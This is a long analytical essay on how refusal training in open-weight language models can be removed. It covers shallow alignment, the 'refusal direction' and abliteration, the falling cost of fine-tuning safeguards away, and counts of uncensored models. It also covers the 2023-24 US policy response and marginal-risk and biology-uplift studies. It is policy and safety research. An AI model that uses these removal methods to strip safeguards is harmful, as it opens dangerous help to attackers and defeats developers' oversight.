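A model acquires most of its knowledge and skill in pretraining. Refusal training changes when the model uses them but leaves most of them in place. An attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model therefore only has to change how it responds to requests about forbidden subjects, not teach it about them.

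In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama 2, which had no refusal training, begin its answers with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. A model that has started to refuse tends to go on refusing, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

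They also compared the chat model with the pretrained model one token at a time. At each point in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the chat model's probabilities differed from the pretrained model's in harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once an answer was under way, the chat model behaved much like the pretrained one.

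This is partly because of how developers train refusals. People who write example answers to harmful requests refuse at the start, and rarely write one that begins to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses immediately rarely starts a harmful answer, so it gets little correction for continuing one.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the same early tokens most. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 such examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent before training to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. They suggest that shallow refusals also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. This is plausible but has less direct support.

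Refusals need not be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of safety examples made a model suppress unsafe text about three times as strongly over a whole answer. Whether such methods can withstand an attacker who has the weights is a separate question.

A second line of research looked at activity inside the model. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in each chat model studied, refusal depended on a single direction in that space. Removing the component along that direction from the model's activity stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Anyone with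 the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them directly, without any new training, a technique known as abliteration.

Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they have distinct directions, and that some refusal behaviour survives when one is removed. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites evidence that recognizing a request as harmful and refusing it are separate processes, so a model may still recognize the harm while it answers. These findings don't make removal much harder in practice, since an attacker can accept a few remaining refusals.

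The pretrained model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the 330 requests, compared with about 80 percent for the Llama 2-Chat model fine-tuned in the 2023 experiments. Meta had released both the pretrained and chat models, so someone who wanted harmful answers gained only modestly from removing refusals, although Yang and colleagues pointed out that chat models follow instructions better and are easier to misuse. Removing refusals matters more when a developer publishes only the chat model, because withholding the pretrained one then does little to prevent harmful answers.

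### Falling costs and spreading copies

By July 2024, Volkov could remove the refusals of Meta's newer Llama 3 in five minutes for the 8-billion-parameter version, with less than $0.50 of GPU rental, and in 45 minutes for the 70-billion one, with less than $2.50. Newer techniques, including abliteration, were faster still. Part of the fall from $200 to $2.50 for a 70-billion-parameter model came from Volkov's reuse of existing training examples, since the earlier figure included the cost of creating them.

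Volkov also claimed that the time needed to remove safeguards had dropped from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov estimated the 2022 figure by scaling up the time another group had taken to teach a small LLaMA model to follow instructions, which is a different task from removing safeguards. The comparison is also between models of similar ability, not similar size, so part of the drop comes from an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024 matching an earlier 65-billion-parameter one. The trend is real, but these numbers overstate how much of it came from better removal methods.

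Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to pay even $2.50, because someone else has already fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can produce a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people attach to their own copy of the model. According to Volkov, a good altered version of Llama 3 70B was public within 20 days.

Researchers have since tried to count such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, with the number of new ones rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The total probably overstates how many models had safeguards removed, because the most downloaded model on the list is the original Mistral 7B, which Volkov gives as an example of a model released without safety training.

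10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts original models separately from copies. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with uncensored models, including Chinese and Japanese terms, checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. These figures count pages on the site, some of which may hold the same weights.

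Production of models with their refusals removed rose after November 2025, when a free program that automates abliteration came into use. 10a Labs found about 89 new original models a month before then and 338 a month afterwards. The program, which did not require users to understand how a model works inside, was used to make more than half of new models in early 2026.

The release of more uncensored models does not necessarily lead to more use of them. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models, and the number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, before the program appeared. The rise coincided with easier ways to install and run models. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly designed to be malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but this classification does not measure how much harm any of them did.

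The copies make it difficult to withdraw an altered model, since deleting the original leaves them in place. But three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies, so Hugging Face could remove a large share of the public ones by acting against a few users. It could not delete files that people had already downloaded.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that nine of the ten models it covers had public versions with refusals removed by November 2026. The study tested public versions of five of these models, but did not check how often versions of the other four still refused. Its subtitle answers the title's question with "not uniformly". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded in its November update that technical ways of reducing the risks of open models "remain immature".

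### What a model without refusals can do

All these experiments show that a model became willing to answer, but they provide much less evidence about whether its answers would help someone cause serious harm. Volkov noted that the attack success rate measures whether a model attempts to reply, so a model with a high rate may still produce gibberish. An attempt at writing malicious software counts as a success even if the program does not run.

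Volkov's results include a case where removing refusals did not give the model an ability it lacked. The test set included requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which counted as successes only if the model produced the right words. The original Llama 3 8B succeeded 27 percent of the time, and three altered versions succeeded 17, 2 and 27 percent of the time. On chemical and biological requests, where an attempt counted as a success, the rate rose from under 4 percent to at least 96 percent. Reciting a text is a different skill from giving technical help, so the copyright result is only an illustration.

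Human ratings are slightly better evidence of real harm. Two annotators for Yang and colleagues rated 76 percent of the altered model's answers as extremely harmful, and the evaluator for Gade and colleagues found most answers at least moderately helpful. Zhan and colleagues got the altered GPT-4 to answer all 16 requests in a harder set, six of them only after further conversation. But people judged these answers by reading them, and an answer that looks detailed and alarming can still be wrong or repeat what a search engine would find.

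The tests of general ability are more worrying than reassuring because they suggest that removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge intact. They consist mostly of exam questions and everyday reasoning, so they can't show that a model knows anything dangerous. But if a future model could give serious help with a weapon, its refusals would not stop someone with the weights from getting that help. An attacker could also train the model for a particular crime. Gade and colleagues expected this to work for deception and harassment but did not try it.

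Gade and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how much harm Llama 2 could do. Lermen and colleagues, in a later revision of their paper, called the risk of misuse from the models available at the time limited. Both groups expected more capable models to be more dangerous and urged developers to assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before releasing its weights.

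## How governments took up the findings in autumn 2023

About three weeks before the first of the five fine-tuning papers came out, a group of US senators heard that someone had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2. Less than seven weeks after that meeting, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that listed the removal of safeguards among the risks of releasing weights. There is little public evidence that the experiments led to the order. A citation shows only that officials knew of a paper, and a reported briefing shows only that they heard a claim. If a policy document resembles a paper from the same month, both may draw on older knowledge.

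### The Senate forum of 13 September

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, hosted the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting with more than 20 technology executives, civil rights leaders and consumer advocates. Schumer said over two-thirds of the Senate attended. Senators could not ask the speakers their own questions in the morning session, and Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters about this.

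One speaker at the first AI Insight Forum in Washington was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology in the public interest. According to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted, Harris said his team had stripped Meta's safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for only $800, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Post attributed its account of the exchange to two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and Meta declined to comment. In the notes to a podcast episode, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), the Center confirmed that its founders had criticized Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg, but gave no details of the experiment.

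It is not entirely clear whether Harris's team retrained the model or jailbroke it. The Post's account implies that they changed the weights, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that they managed to "coax" the model into describing dangerous biological compounds, which sounds more like a jailbreak. A jailbreak would be weaker evidence of the danger of releasing weights, because people were jailbreaking hosted models too. The $800 and the few hours fit retraining better, since typing prompts costs almost nothing.

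In either case, the senators heard about an unpublished experiment, without refusal rates or a description of the method. Harris could not have been citing the fine-tuning papers, which did not exist yet, and $800 is more than any cost they later reported.

Later papers supported his claim that people could remove Llama 2's refusals, and showed that they could do it for no more than he said. The papers did not establish his other claim, that the model could help someone make a weapon. Zuckerberg's reported reply addressed only the weapon claim and did not dispute that people could remove the safeguards. He did not compare the model's answer with what a search would have turned up.

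In public, Zuckerberg and Harris made broader arguments. In his prepared speech, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg agreed that Congress should engage with AI "to support innovation and safeguards" and said that open source gave more people access to these tools and helped level the playing field. Harris said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that some open-source releases were fine, but that in future there might be things "we may not want to" release that way.

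It is unclear how the audience received the exchange. Six months later, Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* reported that Zuckerberg's reply made people laugh, and quoted an unnamed official who said Harris's point "wasn't the slam dunk" he thought it would be. This late, anonymous account is weak evidence of what the senators concluded. Schumer's comments after the meeting suggested that a bill was at least months away, so the forum did not lead directly to any rule about open weights. But the forum is a well-reported case of someone telling lawmakers in person that safeguards could be removed.

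### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the government published it two days later in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two of its passages are relevant to the removal of safeguards, and neither cites research.

The first passage defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and is useful in many contexts. Such a model also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models meet the definition "even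 if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against such uses.

Training a dangerous model to refuse therefore did not exempt it from the definition, whether the model was hosted or open. The jailbreak experiments were a reason not to rely on refusals in hosted models, and the fine-tuning experiments were a stronger reason not to rely on them in open models.

The second passage, section 4.6, covers models whose weights are widely available. It acknowledges that releasing weights can greatly benefit innovation, but calls "the removal of safeguards within the model" a serious security risk. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report back within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, but did not restrict releases on these grounds. The consultation had to cover the risk of people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, the benefits of open models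 for research (including safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

The definition also determined which companies had to report to the government on their training plans, who held their models' weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models had done in red-team tests. Companies did not need approval before deploying a model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an annotated version of the order on 2 November, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out that the order did not specify what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate.

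Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the reporting rule covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Scharre wrote that officials had chosen this figure to catch future systems but not existing ones, and that leaked information put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, about six operations per parameter for each token, puts its training at roughly 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues retrained was too small even to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order expressed concern about the removal of safeguards, but it did not require reporting on the open models in which researchers had demonstrated it.

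The order was in force for less than 15 months before President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### Where the wording may have come from

Scharre connected the definition to fine-tuning. He wrote that training a foundation model could cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one often cost a few hundred. He thought the order mentioned easy modification because anyone could undo a company's refusal training so cheaply, and wrote that such safeguards "can be easily trained away". His colleague Caleb Withers commented on section 4.6 that undoing built-in safeguards had proved "relatively trivial" once developers released the weights for download.

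This is the most direct explanation of the wording, but it comes from outside analysts rather than the order's drafters. Neither Scharre nor Withers named a paper to support it. Their comments show that some policy specialists treated cheap safeguard removal as an established fact within three days of the order.

*BadLlama* came out on 31 October, the day after Biden signed the executive order, so the paper cannot have prompted section 4.6. Its conclusion that safety fine-tuning does not prevent misuse when developers release weights publicly does read almost like a justification for that section. Gade and colleagues might have shared their results with officials earlier, but there is no public evidence that they did.

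Other papers came out early enough to have informed the order. Zou and colleagues published their jailbreak strings in July, and the New York Times covered them. Qi and colleagues released their fine-tuning results on 5 October, 25 days before the order. The drafters may have read both, but neither the order's text nor the dates show that they did.

The forum is another possible, indirect route. Harris was speaking to senators, while the order came from the White House, which had been holding its own meetings with AI companies. A senator or an executive could plausibly have passed on what Harris said, but nobody has documented it.

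The drafters also needed the experiments less than it may seem. Shevlane had explained in 2022 why users could retrain a model once its developer published the weights, and anyone familiar with fine-tuning could have worked this out. Politicians were also worried about open models before the experiments. U.S. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Meta about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment in a letter of 6 June. The emphasis on weapons had other sources as well. Bill Drexel of CNAS recalled that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate hearing in July that AI tools might greatly accelerate work on biological weapons within two to three years.

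This suggests that the experiments quantified a concern officials could already have had. They may have made that concern more persuasive, but the order would make sense without them.

Some of the researchers wanted to influence policy. Palisade Research, which produced the later *Badllama 3*, describes itself in *About Palisade* as "a nonprofit raising policymaker awareness about AI risks". This aim doesn't invalidate its measurements, which resemble other groups' results, but it is a reason to judge the measurements separately from the policy conclusions.

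### Meta's evidence for the Bletchley summit

The British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park the same week. According to Science|Business, the American order came earlier that week, so the summit's discussions cannot have influenced it.

Meta set out its safety policies for the summit and used Llama 2 as an example of careful testing. Meta said that employees, contract workers and outside vendors had red-teamed the model on subjects including criminal planning, human trafficking and unqualified medical advice. It also mentioned the weapons-related tests it had reported in July.

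Meta's examples of how its testers attacked the model were hypothetical questions, misspelled inputs and long conversations. These attacks all target a model whose safeguards are still in place. They are relevant to jailbreaks, but they do not test the claim Harris had made in front of Zuckerberg seven weeks earlier, about what Llama 2 would do after someone had removed its safeguards.

### The Stanford brief of January 2024

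In January 2024 Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI published *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024). The brief summarizes their fine-tuning paper from the previous October and explicitly links its experiments to advice for policymakers. It does not show that any government took that advice.

Harris had used safeguard removal as an argument against Meta's open release. Henderson and colleagues drew a different lesson from a similar experiment. They had removed GPT-3.5's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents, so they wrote that removal was "just as easy and affordable" with closed models as with open ones. Policymakers were then considering restrictions on open releases, including export controls. In their brief, Henderson and colleagues urged them to worry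 less about whether a model was open or closed and more about how people used it and how companies shared information and reduced risks.

Henderson and colleagues also challenged an argument that companies made for lighter regulation. OpenAI had argued that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if the provider ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable precautions. But OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune models or had announced plans to do so, and fine-tuning may remove the safeguards that were meant to make a model low-risk. Biden's order had already rejected a similar argument in its own definition, which covered models "even if" they had safeguards.

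The brief recommended that providers warn customers that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards. A company that adapted a model for a school app, for example, might not realize that it had made the model less safe. The brief also recommended that governments encourage companies to share their safety measures, so that customers could restore them after fine-tuning. Both recommendations would help people who weaken a model by accident but would not stop someone who wants to remove its refusals.

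As a third recommendation, Henderson and colleagues asked for government guidelines on what researchers should release, and for legal protection for those who test models responsibly. They had found that some people who jailbroke models published detailed descriptions of cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites.

The claim that open and closed models carry similar risks is the weakest part of the brief. Henderson and colleagues list five possible defences: filtering a model's original training data, screening the data customers upload, making models harder to retrain for harmful uses, filtering answers, and repeating safety training after a customer fine-tunes the model. They are right that none of these was reliable. But a provider can at least screen data, filter answers and repeat safety training for every customer, which a developer that has released its weights cannot do. Henderson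 and colleagues accept that hosted models may become easier to defend, though perhaps with less privacy for customers, since providers would have to inspect their data.

The comparison was fair for GPT-3.5 as OpenAI offered it that autumn, but it does not apply to hosted models whose providers restrict or do not offer fine-tuning.

### The consultation of February 2024

On 26 February 2024, NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, opened the consultation that Biden had ordered. Its request for comment appeared in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and the public had until 27 March to reply.

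NTIA cited one of the experiments, the jailbreak work by Zou and colleagues. It quoted their paper in a footnote to its statement that "others argue" that open models help people develop attacks on proprietary ones because developers train both on similar data. This is firm evidence that officials knew of the work by early 2024. They used it to support the argument that open models serve as practice targets, not the opposite argument that hosting a model offers less protection than people assume.

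The footnote simplifies the findings. Similar training data was only one of two explanations Zou and colleagues had offered for transfer. The passage NTIA quoted also lists ChatGPT, Bard and Claude without success rates, although the attack usually worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude 2.

NTIA's request for comment did not cite any of the autumn's fine-tuning papers, although Biden had specifically told the agency to ask about fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. It did warn that retraining models was taking less computing power, which created opportunities for malicious actors, but it cited a December 2023 report by Zoe Brammer of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Any influence the fine-tuning experiments had on the request was through other people's work.

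The request also cites, in a footnote, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a September 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. NTIA used it to support the point that open models could help people with fewer resources share in the benefits of AI. The citation does not show whether the report affected the agency's view of the risks.

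Several of NTIA's questions concerned problems that the experiments had exposed. NTIA asked whether effective safeguards were possible for models whose weights were already widely available, and whether anyone could regain control of such weights, at what cost and how reliably. It asked whether websites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail to meet safety standards, and who should set those standards. It also asked whether another form of access might better balance benefit and risk, a question close to the one Shevlane had tried to answer with structured access.

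The fine-tuning results also give a reason to doubt that the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would remain useful. The threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, but removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power. A regulator could know which models exceed the threshold and still have no way to detect when someone alters one.

NTIA also asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and other kinds of software. Zuckerberg had relied on a similar comparison when he told Harris that the same information was on the internet. Checking that comparison would require measuring how much a model without refusals helps a person who already has a search engine, which none of the fine-tuning papers had done.

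## The argument from marginal risk

Zuckerberg's response to Harris, that anyone could find the same information on the internet, was a short version of what became the main reply to the fine-tuning experiments. Its proponents accept that an attacker can remove an open model's refusals. They argue that this matters for policy only if the model then helps with something dangerous that the attacker could not already do with a search engine, an older model or a jailbroken chatbot. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what those alternatives already allow.

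In December 2023, two months after the first fine-tuning papers, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues put the argument to policymakers in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a brief published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They acknowledged that malicious users can easily remove an open model's guardrails, but for most threats they found little evidence that open models increased risk relative to closed models or older technologies.

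Their reasons differed by threat. Propagandists find it harder to spread disinformation than to write it, so making it easier to write changes little. The text of a phishing email is usually harmless, and email filters and operating systems already protect against the malware that comes with it. Information about dangerous pathogens is on Wikipedia, and anyone who wanted to use it would still need a laboratory, equipment and experience. The clear exception was sexual imagery. People had already used open image generators to make fake nude pictures of real people and images of child abuse, and the safeguards on closed models worked relatively well against this.

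Bommasani and colleagues also cited the jailbreak strings of Zou and colleagues and the fine-tuning results of Qi and colleagues as evidence that the safeguards of closed models fail too. Critics of open release were using the same two papers to argue against it.

### Four premises

Anyone who wants to restrict open models because their safeguards are removable needs four premises:

1. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
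2. Without its safeguards, the model can give dangerous help.
3. People who want that help cannot get it as easily elsewhere.
4. Defences outside the model cannot prevent the resulting harm.

All four premises must be true of the same threat. For example, proof that open image generators cause harm does not support a restriction justified by the danger of biological weapons. The 2023 experiments are much more relevant to some premises than to others.

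| Experiments | Premise | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning downloaded chat models until they stop refusing | 1 | Strong support |
| Testing general ability before and after fine-tuning | 2 | Weak support: the models kept their abilities, but the tests did not cover dangerous ones |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service | 3 | Evidence against it, while a provider offers such a service |
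| Jailbreaking hosted models with strings or persuasive prompts | 3 | Evidence against it, varying greatly by model |

Several groups confirmed the first premise, but none of the experiments tested the fourth. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third. An experimenter can test these together by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing what the two groups manage to do. Researchers call the difference uplift.

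The argument that open models serve as practice targets for jailbreaks does not fit this scheme, because it does not need the second premise.

### Six steps for assessing a threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., February 2024) turned the question about marginal risk into a procedure, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but one each worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. NTIA later used marginal risk in its report on open weights.

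If the threat is that someone without laboratory training uses a downloaded model to help make a biological weapon, the six steps would go roughly as follows.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone novice who needs basic instruction poses a different threat from a state laboratory that wants to save time.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, cite a database that lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. The rate is very low, but a count of past attacks cannot rule out a rare one that kills a great many people.
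3. Establish the existing defences. These include controls on the sale of materials and checks on customers who order genetic sequences, which Biden's order, since rescinded, aimed to strengthen.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst compares what the attacker could do with the open model and what the same attacker could do without it, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defences change in response to threats, and AI can contribute to them.
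6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and whether a lack of information is really what stops novices.

Safeguard removal matters mainly at the fourth step, because it determines which model the analyst should test. Comparing a search engine with Llama 2-Chat as Meta released it will underestimate the risk, since a determined attacker would use a version without refusals. The analyst should also account for attacks on closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, again citing the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, so the right comparison may be between an open model with its safeguards removed and a jailbroken hosted one.

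Removal also matters at the fifth step because any new defence has to work outside the model, for instance at companies that sell laboratory materials.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the use of language models to find security flaws in software. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of flawed code, both models identified the problem. Programmers have good reasons to ask for this, so neither model refused, and removing refusals would have made no difference. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for altered sexual images of real people. Users can easily get round the guardrails of an open image generator and fine-tune it to depict a particular person, while the developer of a closed one can enforce its rules.

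These two cases suggest that removing safeguards adds the most risk where a provider can easily tell a harmful request from a legitimate one, because where it can't, the hosted model will also help the attacker.

Kapoor and colleagues gave software flaws their low rating in early 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks had grown. Someone would have to repeat the assessment with current models before relying on it.

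Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found all but one, a study of computer-generated child abuse material, incomplete. In the study of biological risk, Gopal and colleagues asked whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents. They described the threat clearly, but they did not test the third premise, because they did not compare the models' help with information on the internet or examine whether people could jailbreak or fine-tune closed models to get the same help.

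Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Such a study does not settle whether open models add risk. The researchers also acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only threats that someone has already identified.

### Planning an attack with the models of 2023

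Mouton and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, ran one of the first controlled tests of uplift. They recruited 12 teams of three researchers to role-play planning a biological attack. Most teams were meant to include someone with experience of biology and someone who knew language models. The four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model, each a different one. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

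Four biology experts and four security experts scored each written plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The final score was the geometric mean of the plan's biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. This penalizes a plan that is good in only one respect. One team scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its final score was 2.37.

Plans made with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

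This result appeared in January 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues cited it the following month as evidence that language models gave attackers little beyond what the internet already offered. It is weaker evidence than it looks about open models with their safeguards removed. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and teams using it often went back to Google. Mouton and colleagues had given the teams some guidance on jailbreaking, but several still complained that the model was hard to use. The experiment tested models with their refusals largely in place, whereas someone running an open model can remove them.

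One extra team, skilled at jailbreaking but with no background in biology or operations, came closer to testing this. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Judging by the chat logs, the team seems to have done well because it read the scientific literature carefully, with little help from the jailbreaks. Its score is also not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

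The study was small, with four plans in one group and eight in the other, and scores varied widely, from 2.99 to 4.32 among teams with only the internet. A modest benefit from the models would therefore have been hard to detect. Walsh (2024), discussing the limitations of such studies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that RAND's researchers had concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Twelve plans are too few to establish that conclusion. The report makes weaker claims in places, and states that the researchers did not measure how far the models were from being dangerous.

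### A laboratory trial with the models of 2025

Defenders of open models often argue that the real obstacle to making a weapon is the practical work rather than the planning. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help with that work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial is the largest public one of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

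The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

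The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of people without models. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

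The main comparison is not very informative because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial ended, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with access making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. In a separate analysis of partial progress, the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

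The study's other findings suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices would have had difficulty noticing the errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers could check this.

On the second and third premises, this is better evidence than the RAND study because it measured what people did and used much stronger models. Those models also ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers, though presumably with their refusal training intact. But the models were hosted, and the trial had no group using an open model. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which defences outside the model can make difficult. Hong and colleagues warn against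 treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since people will become better at using models and developers will build tools around them.

Other researchers at RAND have moved away from the reassuring reading of the 2024 study. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb. A single case shows that some determined amateurs can acquire such skills, but not how many could or how much a language model would help. The trial's results, published seven weeks later, were mixed. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally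 learn it from a mentor. But very few in either group completed the whole sequence.

### Marginal to what?

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each of ten successive open models raises a novice's chance of success by 10 percent over the one before. No single release looks alarming, because a slightly weaker model is already available, but together the ten multiply the chance by about 2.6.

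Kapoor and colleagues partly avoid this problem. Their second and third steps cover risks and defences in the absence of open models, so earlier open releases should not count as part of the background. In practice, a company defending its latest release will point to the models that people can already download, which is reasonable when the decision is only about that release. But a government deciding on a general rule needs to compare a world in which such releases continue with one in which they stop, so the starting point has to stay fixed.

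Hosted models raise the baseline too. If attackers can jailbreak hosted models that are well ahead of the best open ones, a new open model gives them little that they could not already get. The size of that lead therefore matters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to narrow. By July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described open models as catching up within a few months. Early that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model comparable to one of OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic then moved ahead again, but an update brought DeepSeek close behind them. Meta's Llama 4, by contrast, fell short of expectations.

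These figures describe models from 2024 and mid-2025, and one release can considerably change a gap measured in months. They also describe general ability. An open model might be a few months behind at programming but much further behind, or not behind at all, in knowledge relevant to weapons.

A lag reduces marginal risk only if attackers can use the hosted model's dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If those safeguards work, the first open model with the same abilities will be the first to make them available to attackers. A year's lag would then delay the added risk without reducing it. Better protection for hosted models thus strengthens the third premise and the case against releasing an equally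 capable open model. The premise was hard to defend in 2023, when customers could remove GPT-3.5's refusals through OpenAI's own service.

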